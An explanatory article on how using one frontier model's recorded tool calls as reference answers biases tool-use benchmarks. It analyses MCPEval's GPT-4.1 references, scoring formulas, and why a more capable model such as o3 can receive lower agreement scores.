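# Using one frontier model's tool calls as the reference answer: how ground-truth bias distorts comparisons of other models' tool use

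## How are one model's tool calls used to grade another's?

Tool-use evaluation measures how well a language model operates external software, such as a booking system or a database. Many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) store a list of tool calls that count as correct for each task and give a model points for reproducing that list. In some benchmarks, the builders recorded the list from another language model, usually one of the strongest available at the time. Most tasks can be done correctly in more than one way, so the recorded list can favour some models for reasons unrelated to correctness. This error is called ground-truth bias, after "ground truth", the usual machine-learning term for the answers that a test treats as right.

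### Tool calls, trajectories and the Model Context Protocol

A tool call is a structured request by a model to run a named function with given arguments. The model only produces text, so the software around it reads the request, runs the function and passes the result back. In a sample request from the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, the name is `get_weather` and the only argument is `location`, with the value "New York". The result is a short text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much models resemble each other in their use of tools, also describes every call by its name, arguments and result. Grading by comparison concentrates on names and arguments because the model chooses them, while the result depends on the tool.

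A trajectory is the ordered record of a model's tool calls and their results on one task. Models often cannot plan all their calls in advance, because later calls need information that earlier ones return. For example, a model may search by city to get a hotel's identifier, then use that identifier in a call that fetches the hotel's details. Yang and colleagues add the model's replies to the user to this record, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tool-calling tests, also includes the changing state of the system that the tools act on. A comparison with a stored answer normally uses only the calls.

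The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting models to tools and data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched it as an open standard in 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, developers can either expose their data through MCP servers or build applications, called MCP clients, that connect to those servers. GitHub's *Measuring what matters* explains that a server publishes a list of its tools, with what each one does and which inputs it needs. The client passes this list to the model and relays the model's calls. Evaluators can therefore use the same software to test different models on the same tools and log all their calls in the same form.

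### Where the reference trajectory comes from

A reference trajectory is the sequence of tool calls that a benchmark stores as the right answer. Traditionally, a human annotator reads the task, works out the calls and writes them down. A careful annotator may also notice that a task is ambiguous, but the work is slow, and the annotator has to learn the tools first.

A program can also start from the solution and build the task backwards. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) largely takes this approach. For tasks with dependent steps, the researchers first built a graph of the tools, with an arrow from one tool to another wherever the first tool's output could serve as an input to the second. They then composed sequences of tools by hand and specified which output fills which input. A language model filled in the details and wrote a user request to fit each sequence. For tasks with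 independent steps, a language model also proposed the calls themselves. Both kinds of task went through automated checks and human review.

Working backwards guarantees at least one solution, but there may be others. To limit these, He and colleagues kept only one tool where several did the same job, such as several flight-search services. This removes alternatives that come from duplicate tools, though a task may still allow a different order of calls or an additional check.

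The method that matters most for ground-truth bias is to run a strong model once and record what it does. That model is then the reference model. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPEval*, automated the process at Salesforce AI Research:

1. The software collects the tool descriptions from an MCP server and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model writes tasks from the descriptions, trying to include all the information that the calls will need.
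3. A frontier agent, meaning a leading model equipped to call tools, attempts each task with real calls.
4. If the agent succeeds, the software stores its trajectory as the reference. If it fails, the agent requests a revised task description and the attempt starts again.
5. The models under test receive the same tasks, and the software compares their calls with the reference.

In the published experiments, Liu and colleagues used tool calls from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the references and compared ten other models with it on 676 tasks. A successful run at step 4 is good evidence that the recorded calls can work, but none of the steps involves searching for a different set of calls that would also work.

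The practice is older than MCP. ToolBench, a 2023 collection of tasks built on web services from the RapidAPI marketplace, took its solution paths from ChatGPT but used them mainly as training material. He and colleagues note that its grading relied on pass rates and win rates for the final answer.

Recorded references are attractive mainly because they lower annotation costs. *AsyncTool* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several tasks at once, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to reduce manual annotation. Gemini rewrote the task descriptions and produced strictly ordered calls to match. People then checked the output and corrected calls with wrong arguments and descriptions that did not fit the order of the calls. Correcting a draft still takes human time, but less than writing every trajectory by hand.

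Also, annotators can hardly keep up with the pace at which new tools seem to be appearing. In its July release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. No step in MCPEval has to wait for a person, so a team with a new server could plausibly have tasks and references for it within hours.

### From a reference to a score

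An agreement score measures how closely a model's tool calls match the reference trajectory. Before calculating one, the software has to pair the model's calls with reference calls, which is harder when the model uses the same tool several times. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *AuditKIT*, reviewed the scoring code of eight existing tools and found that several pair calls greedily, meaning they accept the first suitable match for each call and never reconsider it. Suppose the model's first call could match either of two reference calls and its second call could match only one of them. A greedy program may give that one to the first call and leave the second unmatched, even though both could have been matched. Arora and colleagues' own library searches for the largest possible set of pairs.

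Three partial scores usually follow. Liu and colleagues describe theirs only in words, so the formulas below are one reasonable reading.

- **Name match** is the share of the reference's calls for which the model called a tool of the same name. With *n* calls in the reference and *m* of them paired, it equals *m*/*n*.
- **Argument match** is the average agreement between the arguments of the model's calls and those of the reference. A call with identical arguments gets 1, and a call with nothing in common gets 0.
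- **Order match** measures how far the calls follow the reference's sequence. A common formula finds the longest series of reference calls that the model made in the same relative order, with or without other calls in between, and divides its length by *n*.

MCPEval combines them into an overall score:

overall score = 0.4 × name match + 0.4 × argument match + 0.2 × order match

These weights are defaults that users can change. Liu and colleagues do not derive them from data on which kind of mismatch makes a task fail.

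A benchmark may also report a verdict for each task. Under strict match, a model gets full credit if its tool names, arguments and order all match the reference exactly, and no credit otherwise. Flexible match tolerates arguments or order that are similar but not identical. MCPEval sets the similarity threshold at 0.6 for argument values and 0.5 for order.

Benchmarks define similarity differently. *From Text to Voice* (2026), which compares spoken with written requests, uses a soft measure that requires an exact match for the tool's name and any non-text argument. Text arguments get a graded score from AlignScore, which automatically measures how well two passages agree. Under a rule like this, a search for a "cheap hotel" could get most of the credit if the reference has "budget hotel", but a booking for three guests instead of two would get none for that argument.

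Labels such as "exact match" are not standard either. In TRAJECT-Bench, "exact match" compares only the tool names, and a separate score covers the arguments. MLflow, a toolkit for building and testing AI applications, includes a *ToolCallCorrectness Judge* that lets a developer supply expected tool names with or without arguments. It ignores the order of the calls unless the developer asks it to check. A trajectory with the right tools and one wrong argument can therefore pass as an exact match in one benchmark and fail a strict match in another.

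### A worked example: cancelling a flight

Suppose a customer asks an airline's assistant to cancel a flight and gives a name, an email address and a postcode. The reference model makes three calls to look up the customer by email, read the reservation and cancel it. The model under test makes two calls, one to look up the customer by name and postcode and one to cancel the reservation. Both runs cancel the right flight.

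This difference is realistic. Yang and colleagues use flight cancellation to illustrate optional tools, which some successful models call on a task and others do not. Every model has to call `cancel_reservation`, but only some also call `get_reservation_details` to double-check.

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The two lookups are separate tools with different names.
- Either lookup returns the code of the customer's only reservation, so the model can cancel without reading the reservation first.
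- The airline has no rule that requires reading it.
- The cancellation takes one argument, the reservation code, and both models give the same code.
- The scoring software pairs calls only if their tool names are identical, and it does not penalise extra calls.

The strict score is 0 because the tested model's lookup has a different name and different arguments from the reference's, and one reference call is missing. Any one of these differences would have made the score 0.

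The weighted score also depends on how the software treats unpaired reference calls. The name match is 1/3, since only the cancellation is paired with one of the three reference calls. When scoring arguments and order, the software can count the two unpaired reference calls as zeros, which gives 1/3 for both scores. Or it can leave them out and score only the paired call, which gives 1 for both, since its argument is correct and a single call cannot be out of order.

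| | Unpaired calls count as zero | Unpaired calls left out |
|---|---|---|
| Name match | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Argument match | 1/3 | 1 |
| Order match | 1/3 | 1 |
| Weighted score | 0.33 | 0.73 |

The two results are 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.33 and 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.73. The reference model would get 1 if compared with its own recording.

MCPEval's own software probably works more like the right-hand column. In the averages Liu and colleagues published, all ten models score higher on arguments than on names. That could not happen if unmatched calls scored zero for arguments, provided both averages cover the same calls.

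The tested model may still fail under flexible match. If unpaired calls count as zero, its argument and order scores are both 0.33, below the thresholds of 0.6 and 0.5. If the software leaves unpaired calls out, both scores pass, and the result depends on whether it accepts a lookup tool with another name. MCPEval's thresholds apply to arguments and order, so a different name would presumably still count as an error.

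The way the airline's programmers divided up their tools also affects the result. Suppose they had written a single tool, `find_customer`, that accepts either an email address or a name with a postcode. The tested model would do the same work, but its lookup would now be paired with a reference call that has the same name but different arguments. The name match would rise to 2/3. The weighted score would rise from 0.33 to 0.53 if unpaired calls count as zero. If they are left out, it would fall from 0.73 to 0.67, because the lookup's arguments would now enter the average.

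In the original version with separate tools, half of the points the tested model loses are for finding the customer by a different route and half are for not reading the reservation. Neither difference changed what happened to the flight, and the airline's database would show the same cancellation either way. Arora and colleagues caution that such scores measure adherence to a reference structure and do not on their own establish that a task succeeded. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* writes the assumption behind any pass-or-fail verdict as E(τ) = H(τ), where τ is a trajectory, E is the benchmark's verdict and H is an expert's judgement of whether the task succeeded. For the cancelled flight, strict match gives 0 and an expert would give 1, so the missing points do not correspond to any failure in the task.

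## What happened when GPT-4.1 supplied the reference answers?

In the MCPEval study of July 2025, Liu and colleagues scored ten models on how closely their tool calls matched GPT-4.1's. They also had a language model, called an LLM judge, grade how well each model did the tasks. OpenAI's o3 came sixth in agreement with GPT-4.1 but first in the judge's score for completing the tasks. Liu and colleagues presented the work in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. They published both kinds of score for every model and domain, so readers can see where the two rankings differ.

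### Keeping the tasks that the reference agent can solve

MCPEval rewrites a task whenever GPT-4.1, the reference agent, fails at it, so the final set contains only tasks that GPT-4.1 has already solved as worded. The rewriting is meant to fix unclear tasks, because Liu and colleagues noticed that first drafts sometimes lacked information that the tools required. However, GPT-4.1 may also fail because a well-written task is too hard for it, and the software rewrites that task too. Suppose GPT-4.1 fails 20 of 100 well-written tasks and o3 could solve 15 of those 20. Once GPT-4.1 succeeds on every task in the set, the 15 tasks that favoured o3 will have become easier or been removed. Liu and colleagues do not report how many tasks were rewritten, so the size of this effect is unknown.

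In later instructions for the software, Liu and colleagues recommend having a language model read the recorded run and make the task description more specific. This should make the reference fairer, because a more specific request leaves fewer valid alternatives, but it may also add details of how the reference model did the task to the question. Earlier instructions don't include this step, so the July study probably did not use it.

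### Two rankings of the same models

The 676 tasks covered healthcare, Airbnb listings, sports, US national parks and finance. Seven of the ten models came from OpenAI. The other three were open models, whose weights anyone can download: Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The judge gave each model two scores. The trajectory score covers how the model worked, including its planning, choice of tools and efficiency. The completion score covers whether the response met all the requirements and was accurate, complete and useful. The table shows the strict match score and the completion score, each averaged over the five domains.

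| Model | Strict match | Rank | Judge's completion score | Rank | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.2% | 1 | 80.7% | 2 | −1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.4% | 2 | 78.5% | 5 | −3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 3 | 79.7% | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 68.7% | 4 | 68.6% | 7 | −3 |
| o4-mini | 66.1% | 5 | 79.5% | 4 | +1 |
| o3 | 65.2% | 6 | 94.9% | 1 | +5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.0% | 7 | 67.4% | 8 | −1 |
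| Mistral-Small-24B | 61.1% | 8 | 66.4% | 9 | −1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.6% | 9 | 61.5% | 10 | −1 |
| o3-mini | 56.1% | 10 | 75.6% | 6 | +4 |

GPT-4.1-mini is 14.2 percentage points ahead of o3 on strict match and 16.4 points behind it on completion. Most of the other models rank about the same on both measures. The rank correlation between the two measures, which would be 1 if the rankings were identical and −1 if one were the reverse of the other, is 1 − 6 × 64 / (10 × 99) = 0.61 by our calculation, where 64 is the sum of the squared changes in rank. With only ten models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

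Flexible match changes the ranking only by moving o3 up to fifth and o4-mini down to sixth. Slight differences in arguments therefore do not explain o3's position.

The percentages that Liu and colleagues published are probably averages of partial scores. GPT-4o's strict score of 80.2% therefore probably doesn't mean that it reproduced GPT-4.1's calls exactly on 80.2% of tasks, even though strict match is all or nothing for each task. For o3, the average name, argument and order scores are 0.588, 0.803 and 0.803. MCPEval's default weights combine these into 0.717, almost exactly o3's published flexible score of 71.8%. The same calculation comes within 0.2 percentage points of the flexible score for nine of the ten models, with Mistral-Small-24B as the exception. The strict scores probably work the same way, because the highest rate of exact matches in the appendix is 69.5%, while GPT-4o has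 a strict score of 93.0% in finance.

The completion ranking depends partly on how the scores are averaged. The table gives each domain equal weight, but in the appendix Liu and colleagues also average over individual tasks, so healthcare counts for almost three times as much as sports. By that method o3 is still first, with 0.951, but Qwen3-32B is second, with 0.838, and o3-mini is ninth. Only o3's rise therefore appears under both methods. The appendix also lists only about 5,000 judged runs, although ten models on 676 tasks should produce 6,760. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the two rankings may not cover exactly the same runs.

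### Large differences between domains

Finance differs sharply from everything else, which the averages don't show. The last column of the table below gives the rank correlation between strict match and completion across all ten models, which we again calculated ourselves.

| Domain | o3, strict match | o3, completion | Rank correlation, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 86.0% | 97.1% | 0.85 |
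| National parks | 44.0% | 90.8% | 0.03 |
| Airbnb | 66.0% | 97.4% | −0.31 |
| Healthcare | 62.0% | 94.8% | −0.35 |
| Sports | 68.0% | 94.5% | −0.41 |

In finance, strict match and completion largely agree. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score at least 92% on both. The three open models score between 38% and 51% on strict match and between 34% and 45% on completion. Some models apparently could not do these tasks, and comparing their tool calls with GPT-4.1's was enough to show this.

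In the other four domains, a model's agreement with GPT-4.1 barely predicts its completion score. With only ten models, none of those four correlations differs reliably from zero, so the negative signs are weak evidence of an inverse relationship. The most striking reversal is in healthcare, where GPT-4.1-mini is first on strict match (89.0%) and ninth on completion (78.1%), while o3 is ninth on strict match and first on completion. But o3-mini is last on both (28.0% and 54.1%), so even in healthcare a low agreement score can accompany poor work.

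Averaged over the four domains other than finance, o3, o4-mini and o3-mini rank in the bottom three on strict match and the top three on completion. All three are OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They cause most of the disagreement between the two measures, since the other seven models rank in nearly the same order on both (rank correlation 0.86). GPT-4.1's recorded calls therefore worked reasonably well for ranking those seven against each other, but badly for comparing them with the o-series.

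o4-mini's finance result looks wrong. Its strict score is 79.0%, yet the judge gave it only 37.2% for its trajectories and 36.8% for completion. It is hard to see how a model could match the reference so closely and score so badly with the judge unless something went wrong with its final responses or the grading. o4-mini averages 90.2% on completion in the other four domains, so its fourth place overall depends heavily on a finance result that Liu and colleagues do not explain.

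### Does resemblance to GPT-4.1 explain the match scores?

Liu and colleagues think the match scores reflect, at least in part, alignment with GPT-4.1's approach rather than the absolute quality of a model's tool calls. They suggest that o3 may simply use the tools differently, and they consider the judge's scores the more objective measure of performance.

The partial scores are consistent with this. Under the default weights, o3 scores about 0.125 lower than GPT-4o, and tool names account for 0.082 of that gap, or roughly two-thirds. This means o3 often used a different tool from GPT-4.1 or left out a call that GPT-4.1 had made. Where the calls could be compared, o3's arguments were fairly close to the reference, averaging 0.803 against 0.876 for GPT-4o.

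The Airbnb domain has only two tools, one to search for listings and one to fetch a listing's details, so a model can hardly pick an unusual tool. Most of the mismatch there must come from the number of calls and their arguments, for example when one model opens the details of three listings and another opens one. On these tasks o3 scores 66.0% on strict match and 97.4% on completion. If the judge was right, most of the missing calls were unnecessary, but the match score would be the same if the judge was too generous and o3 skipped details that the user needed.

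GPT-4.1-mini has the highest scores of all ten models for arguments (0.878) and order (0.887). Liu and colleagues also suggest that OpenAI distilled it from GPT-4.1, meaning that OpenAI trained the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. They did not test this, and their own figures give it little support. GPT-4o scores almost as high, with 0.876 for arguments and 0.873 for order, and it beats GPT-4.1-mini on tool names. The version of GPT-4o in the study dates from August 2024, eight months before the GPT-4.1 version that supplied the references, so OpenAI cannot have distilled it from that model. Evidently a model can agree closely with GPT-4.1 without being distilled from it. Belonging to the 4.1 series does not guarantee close agreement either, since GPT-4.1-nano has a strict score of only 68.7%.

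GPT-4o's lead could also reflect competence. It is second on completion and beats GPT-4.1-mini on both measures. A model that does most tasks properly will often make the same calls as another competent model, especially where a task leaves little choice. We can't tell from the study how much of GPT-4o's 80.2% comes from competence and how much from habits it shares with GPT-4.1.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the open models trail on both averages because of a mixture of real weakness and different style. The results by domain support both explanations. In finance, the open models do badly on every measure. In healthcare, all three have completion scores of 83.5% or more, above GPT-4o's 79.9%, but their strict scores are five to seven points below GPT-4o's. Anyone choosing a healthcare model by agreement alone would pick GPT-4o over all three, despite its lower completion score from the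 judge.

Elsewhere Liu and colleagues are more confident in the match scores. They report a correlation of 0.43 between tool-call scores and completion scores, and treat it as support for the framework because the two methods seem to capture related aspects of performance. At that correlation, one score accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. Much of that 18% may come from finance, where both scores vary very widely. They say the correlation covers 172 combinations of model and domain, but ten models and five domains make only 50.

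The caveat about GPT-4.1 is easy to miss. Liu and colleagues first report that the GPT-4 models lead across domains, and explain the problem with the reference answers only in the next part of their discussion. VentureBeat's *Open source MCPEval makes protocol level agent testing plug and play* reported that GPT-4 models often had the best results but did not mention that a GPT-4 model had supplied the reference answers.

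### How much weight can the judge's scores bear?

The case for o3 depends on the judge, which Liu and colleagues identify only as a "frontier LLM". In the sample commands that come with their software, the judge is GPT-4o. The study may have used GPT-4o too, but sample commands are weak evidence.

The paper also does not say whether the judge saw GPT-4.1's calls. The sample commands suggest that it did not. The command that calculates match scores takes one file with the tested model's runs and another with the references, while the command that starts the judge takes only the file of runs, though that file might contain a copy of the reference. *LiveMCP-101* (2025), another benchmark built on MCP, prints its whole judge prompt, which includes the reference calls and an instruction that the model's approach does not need to match them exactly.

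Neither uncertainty does much to explain o3's first place. If the judge saw the reference, it would, if anything, probably have marked o3 down for departing from it. If GPT-4o was the judge and favoured its own answers, that should have helped GPT-4o rather than o3.

Length is a more serious concern. One of the four parts of the completion score is completeness, which Liu and colleagues define as the depth and breadth of the response, and a longer answer can easily look deeper and broader. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which presents a benchmark that uses real MCP servers, warns that judges of this kind may score long answers differently from short correct ones. o3's lead over GPT-4o is larger on completeness (0.955 against 0.767) than on coverage of the user's requirements (0.969 against 0.838). One would expect this pattern if the judge rewarded length, but also if o3 really did give fuller answers.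 Liu and colleagues do not publish response lengths, which would have allowed a simple check, or break down accuracy by model.

In healthcare, o3 also ranks ninth on the judge's trajectory score, with 83.6% against 92.4% for GPT-4o. The judge therefore scored o3 above GPT-4o for results but below it for trajectories, and the second finding is consistent with the match scores. o3 may have taken a longer or less orderly route to a good answer, or the judge may favor the same kinds of routes as GPT-4.1. The healthcare result is not typical, since o3 ranks third for trajectories across all five domains.

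### Do other benchmarks also put o3 ahead?

Benchmarks that check results with programs need neither a reference trajectory nor an LLM judge. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, August 2025) tested many of the same models on 231 tasks checked this way. Like MCPEval, it came from Salesforce AI Research, and the two papers share two authors, Silvio Savarese and Caiming Xiong. *MCP-Universe* criticises MCPEval for relying on an LLM judge, partly because judges favour certain styles and partly because they cannot know live data such as current prices.

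o3 completed 26.4% of the tasks and o4-mini 26.0%, against 18.2% for GPT-4.1 and 15.6% for GPT-4o. The order is the opposite of the one that agreement with GPT-4.1 gave, and both o-series models beat the reference model itself. In financial analysis o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 were level at 40%, with GPT-4o at 35%. This fits MCPEval's finance results, where o3 and GPT-4o were also close on both measures.

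o3 completed more tasks in full, but its advantage is less clear if partial success counts. Luo and colleagues apply several checks to each task, and GPT-4.1 passed a slightly larger share of them on average (41.3% against 39.0% for o3). o3 was especially weak at following format rules, passing 73.5% of those checks against 95.7% for GPT-4.1.

A second benchmark, *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), shows a much wider gap between o3 and GPT-4.1-mini. It checks the final state of the system with a script for each of its 127 tasks. On tasks in Notion, a note-taking and database application, o3 succeeded 24.1% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 1.8%. MCPEval's strict scores, by contrast, put GPT-4.1-mini well ahead of o3.

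Both sets of tasks are much harder than MCPEval's, and neither shows what o3 did in the 676 tasks that Liu and colleagues used. Still, the results on them make it less plausible that o3's high completion score reflected only the judge's preferences.

### The missing human check

No person graded the runs in the MCPEval study, so a mismatch between o3 and GPT-4.1 could be a valid alternative that the match score wrongly penalised, or a real mistake that the judge did not penalise because the final answer read well. Both probably occurred, but the published averages don't show how common each was.

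The study also lacks a score for GPT-4.1 itself, which Liu and colleagues could have obtained by giving the judge the reference trajectories along with the other runs. If GPT-4.1 had scored about 80% on completion, like GPT-4o, the references would have come from a model that the judge rated well below o3. A score near 100% would have made the references look much more trustworthy, though other routes could still have been correct.

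Liu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic verification can introduce bias or store wrong answers, especially for ambiguous or open-ended tasks. They propose using several sources for verification and judging in future. A smaller step would help with their existing results. Someone with medical knowledge could read a few dozen of the healthcare runs in which o3 differed from GPT-4.1 and count how many answered the user's question correctly.

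## How can a better model get a lower agreement score?

A better model gets a lower agreement score when it solves more tasks than another model but takes the reference model's route less often. Simple arithmetic shows how much less often it has to do so.

### The agreement formula

Take a benchmark that stores one reference trajectory per task and uses strict match. Count a run as correct if its calls do what the task requires. The expected score then depends on four probabilities:

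- *q* is the chance that the reference is correct.
- *p* is the chance that the tested model is correct.
- *s* is the chance that the model's calls match the reference when both are correct.
- *e* is the chance that the model repeats the reference's calls when the reference is wrong.

Suppose also that the two models' successes are independent across tasks, so that the tested model is no more likely to succeed where the reference model did. The agreement score is then

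A = q·p·s + (1 − q)·e

The term q·p·s covers the tasks that the reference gets right. The model also gets a share *p* of these right, and its calls match the reference's in a share *s* of the tasks that both get right. The term (1 − q)·e covers the tasks that the reference gets wrong, where the model can score only by making the same mistake. Tasks that only one of the two gets right add nothing to the agreement score, because identical calls would have had the same result.

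An evaluator wants to know *p*, but the score also depends on *s*, which reflects tool-use style, such as whether a model reads a booking before cancelling it.

### A worse model with a higher score

Suppose the reference is correct on 90% of tasks. Model X solves 95% of tasks, matches the reference's tool calls on 60% of the tasks they both solve, and repeats 10% of the reference's mistakes. Model Y solves only 80% of tasks, but it matches the reference on 85% of the tasks they both solve and repeats 40% of the reference's mistakes.

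X: 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.513 + 0.010 = 0.523

Y: 0.9 × 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.612 + 0.040 = 0.652

Y wins by 13 points, although it is 15 points worse at the tasks. The table builds up the two scores step by step.

| | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model solves | 0.950 | 0.800 | X by 15.0 points |
| Tasks both the model and the reference solve | 0.855 | 0.720 | X by 13.5 points |
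| Shared successes with matching calls | 0.513 | 0.612 | Y by 9.9 points |
| Final score, with copied mistakes added | 0.523 | 0.652 | Y by 12.9 points |

The lead changes hands when the software rejects correct runs that differ from the reference. This costs X 34 points and Y only 11.

The values of *e* here are too high if each model's failures are strictly independent of the reference's. A model that copies a wrong trajectory also fails the task, and an independent X would fail only 5% of the tasks that the reference gets wrong. Its *e* could therefore be at most 0.05, and Y's at most 0.20. With those values, X scores 0.518 and Y scores 0.632, so Y still leads by 11 points. In practice, models tend to fail on the same tasks, which makes higher values of *e* possible.

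### The condition for a reversal

If the error term is small, X scores below Y when q·p_X·s_X < q·p_Y·s_Y. Cancelling *q* and rearranging gives

p_X / p_Y < s_Y / s_X

The ranking reverses if Y's advantage in matching the reference is proportionally larger than X's advantage in solving tasks. Here X solves 1.19 times as many tasks as Y, but Y matches the reference 1.42 times as often. Y would keep the higher agreement score until its success rate fell to about 67%.

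Since *q* cancels out, checking the references for mistakes doesn't prevent the reversal. With perfect references, X would score 0.57 and Y 0.68.

Even a flawless model with X's habits would score below Y. With p = 1, the formula gives 0.9 × 1 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.55, ten points below Y. The exact score would be 0.54, because a flawless model never copies a mistake.

Partial credit reduces the penalty for taking a different route, but it also gives points to failed runs, such as those where a model picks the right tools but gets one argument wrong. This helps the weaker model more. If every failed run earned half credit on the tasks that the reference solves, X would gain 2 points and Y would gain 9.

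*NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) contains a reversal of this kind. It tested models on more than 1,800 tasks in which the output of one call feeds into another. Each task has one stored sequence of calls, which was run to confirm that it produced the right answer, so *q* is close to 1 and the score is roughly p·s. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o reached the right answer on 60% of tasks but matched the stored sequence on only 28%, so its *s* was about 0.47. Llama 3.1 405B reached the right answer more often than Mixtral-8x7B (14% against 9%) but matched the stored sequence less often (7% against 9%). A larger model from Mixtral's developer helped write about a quarter of the tasks, which may have favoured Mixtral.

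A larger reversal in the same results is less trustworthy. With one example in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 matched the reference calls on 9% of tasks and answered 43% correctly, while xLAM-8x22b matched on 12% and answered 3% correctly. Matching calls should produce the right answer, so xLAM-8x22b should have answered at least 12% correctly. The two measures probably treated some formatting errors differently.

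DeepSeek-V3's results also show that a model's *s* can change with the number of examples it is given. With three examples instead of one, its matches rose from 9% to 29% and its correct answers from 43% to 60%, which raised its *s* from 0.21 to 0.48. This is probably in part because the model learned the expected form of the calls from the examples.

### Longer tasks leave more room to differ

Longer tasks usually offer more free choices, and strict match requires the model to make the same choice as the reference every time. A model that agrees with the reference 90% of the time on each choice will match the whole trajectory 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time if there are six choices, and 35% of the time if there are ten.

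*EnvFactory* (2026), which describes a method for training models to use tools, gives two examples of such choices. A model can make independent read-only calls in any order, so three such calls have six possible orders. Parameters such as `limit`, which typically caps the number of results, can also vary between equally valid runs.

Small differences in habit therefore grow into large differences in *s*. Over six choices, a model that follows the reference about 92% of the time at each choice gets X's 0.60, and one that follows it about 97% of the time gets Y's 0.85. This assumes the choices are independent. If one habit, such as checking every record before changing it, affects several choices, a model will tend to match the reference at all of them or none, and whole-trajectory matches will be more common than under independence.

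Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *TIER* that the penalty on valid alternatives grows with the number of steps. They trained a small Qwen model with a reward for matching reference trajectories. It solved 90% of one-call tasks, 24% of four-call tasks and none of the tasks with five or six calls. When trained with their own reward, which uses no reference trajectories, the same model solved at least 90% of tasks at every length.

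Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the collapse to the penalty for valid alternatives, but another of their experiments casts doubt on this. When they removed their own reward's check that the calls run, accuracy at five and six calls was again zero, although nothing penalised alternatives. The argument that longer tasks have more valid routes is sound, but the training results are weak evidence for it.

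Strong models can also have a low *s* because they make extra calls. In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025), GPT-5 was the best model tested, solving 72.5% of tasks that required 5 calls, against 12.0% for GPT-4.1. Yet its successful runs averaged 11.5 calls on tasks that needed 10, and 22 on tasks that needed 20. Many of these correct runs would fail a strict match that allows no extra calls.

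### Which faults change the ranking?

Rejecting valid alternatives lowers every score, but it changes the ranking only if *s* differs between models. If X and Y both had an *s* of 0.60, they would score 0.513 and 0.432, ignoring copied mistakes. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 8, with X still ahead. The bias in a comparison therefore depends on how much the models differ in style, which Yang and colleagues have measured.

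A model gets no credit for solving a task that the reference gets wrong. This lowers every model's score by the same proportion if the models' successes are independent of the reference's mistakes. But a model that copies a mistake does get credit, which can change the ranking because some models copy more than others. Copying can add points only on tasks the reference gets wrong, so with q = 0.9 it can add at most 10 points, and it accounts for 3 of the 13 points in Y's lead. Liu and colleagues stored GPT-4.1's trajectory only when it appeared to succeed, so copied mistakes probably affect their results less than valid alternatives do.

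Multiple-choice tests isolate the effect of copied mistakes because each question has only one right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one set of questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, compared with the 33% and 13% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. Two wrong trajectories have far more ways to differ than two wrong multiple-choice answers, so *e* is probably lower for tool calls.

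Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key. This overrated models less accurate than the key, especially models related to it, and underrated more accurate ones. A model gains a point whenever it makes the same mistake as the key and loses a point whenever it is right and the key is wrong. Strong models gain fewer points this way and lose more.

Random variation also affects agreement scores. Models don't always make the same calls when they repeat a task, so even the reference model would not fully match its own recording. Suppose it reads the booking first in 80% of runs. A second run then matches the recorded one at that choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Another model that always reads the booking first matches 80% of the time, so it can score higher than the reference model itself.

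Correct runs can vary widely. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes an attempt to score successful coding runs only against solutions found in other runs. This failed because correct solutions differed in details such as variable names and where checks were placed, and the other runs often contained nothing close enough.

If randomness affects all models equally, it mostly lowers their scores together. In the MCPEval study, it may have affected some models more than others. Liu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0.01 for most models. They left o3 and the other o-series models at the default because OpenAI's interface did not allow a change. Some of o3's disagreement with GPT-4.1 could therefore come from randomness rather than style, but the published averages are not enough to separate the two.

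Chance also affects which model ranks first in a small test. With 50 tasks, the difference between X's and Y's scores has a standard error of about 10 points, so X would rank first roughly one time in ten. With 676 tasks, as in MCPEval, the standard error is under 3 points and Y would almost always rank first. Adding tasks reduces the noise but not the bias, so a larger benchmark produces the wrong ranking more often.

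### Hard tasks are hard for every model

The independence assumption is unrealistic. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. Even if every model had failed 80% of the questions, independent failures would produce only about three such questions. Some of the 160 may have a wrong official answer, but models clearly tend to fail the same questions.

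The formula can account for this by using the model's success rate on the tasks that the reference solves in place of *p*. These tasks are easier than average, so the rate is usually higher than *p*. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* illustrates the difference with a constructed example, in which a test that detects 80% of true cases appears to detect 96% when the reference is another test that finds only half the cases and tends to miss the same ones as the first test.

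Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap. In the notation used here, the share of tasks that both models fail is

(1 − q)(1 − p) + ρ·√(q(1 − q)·p(1 − p))

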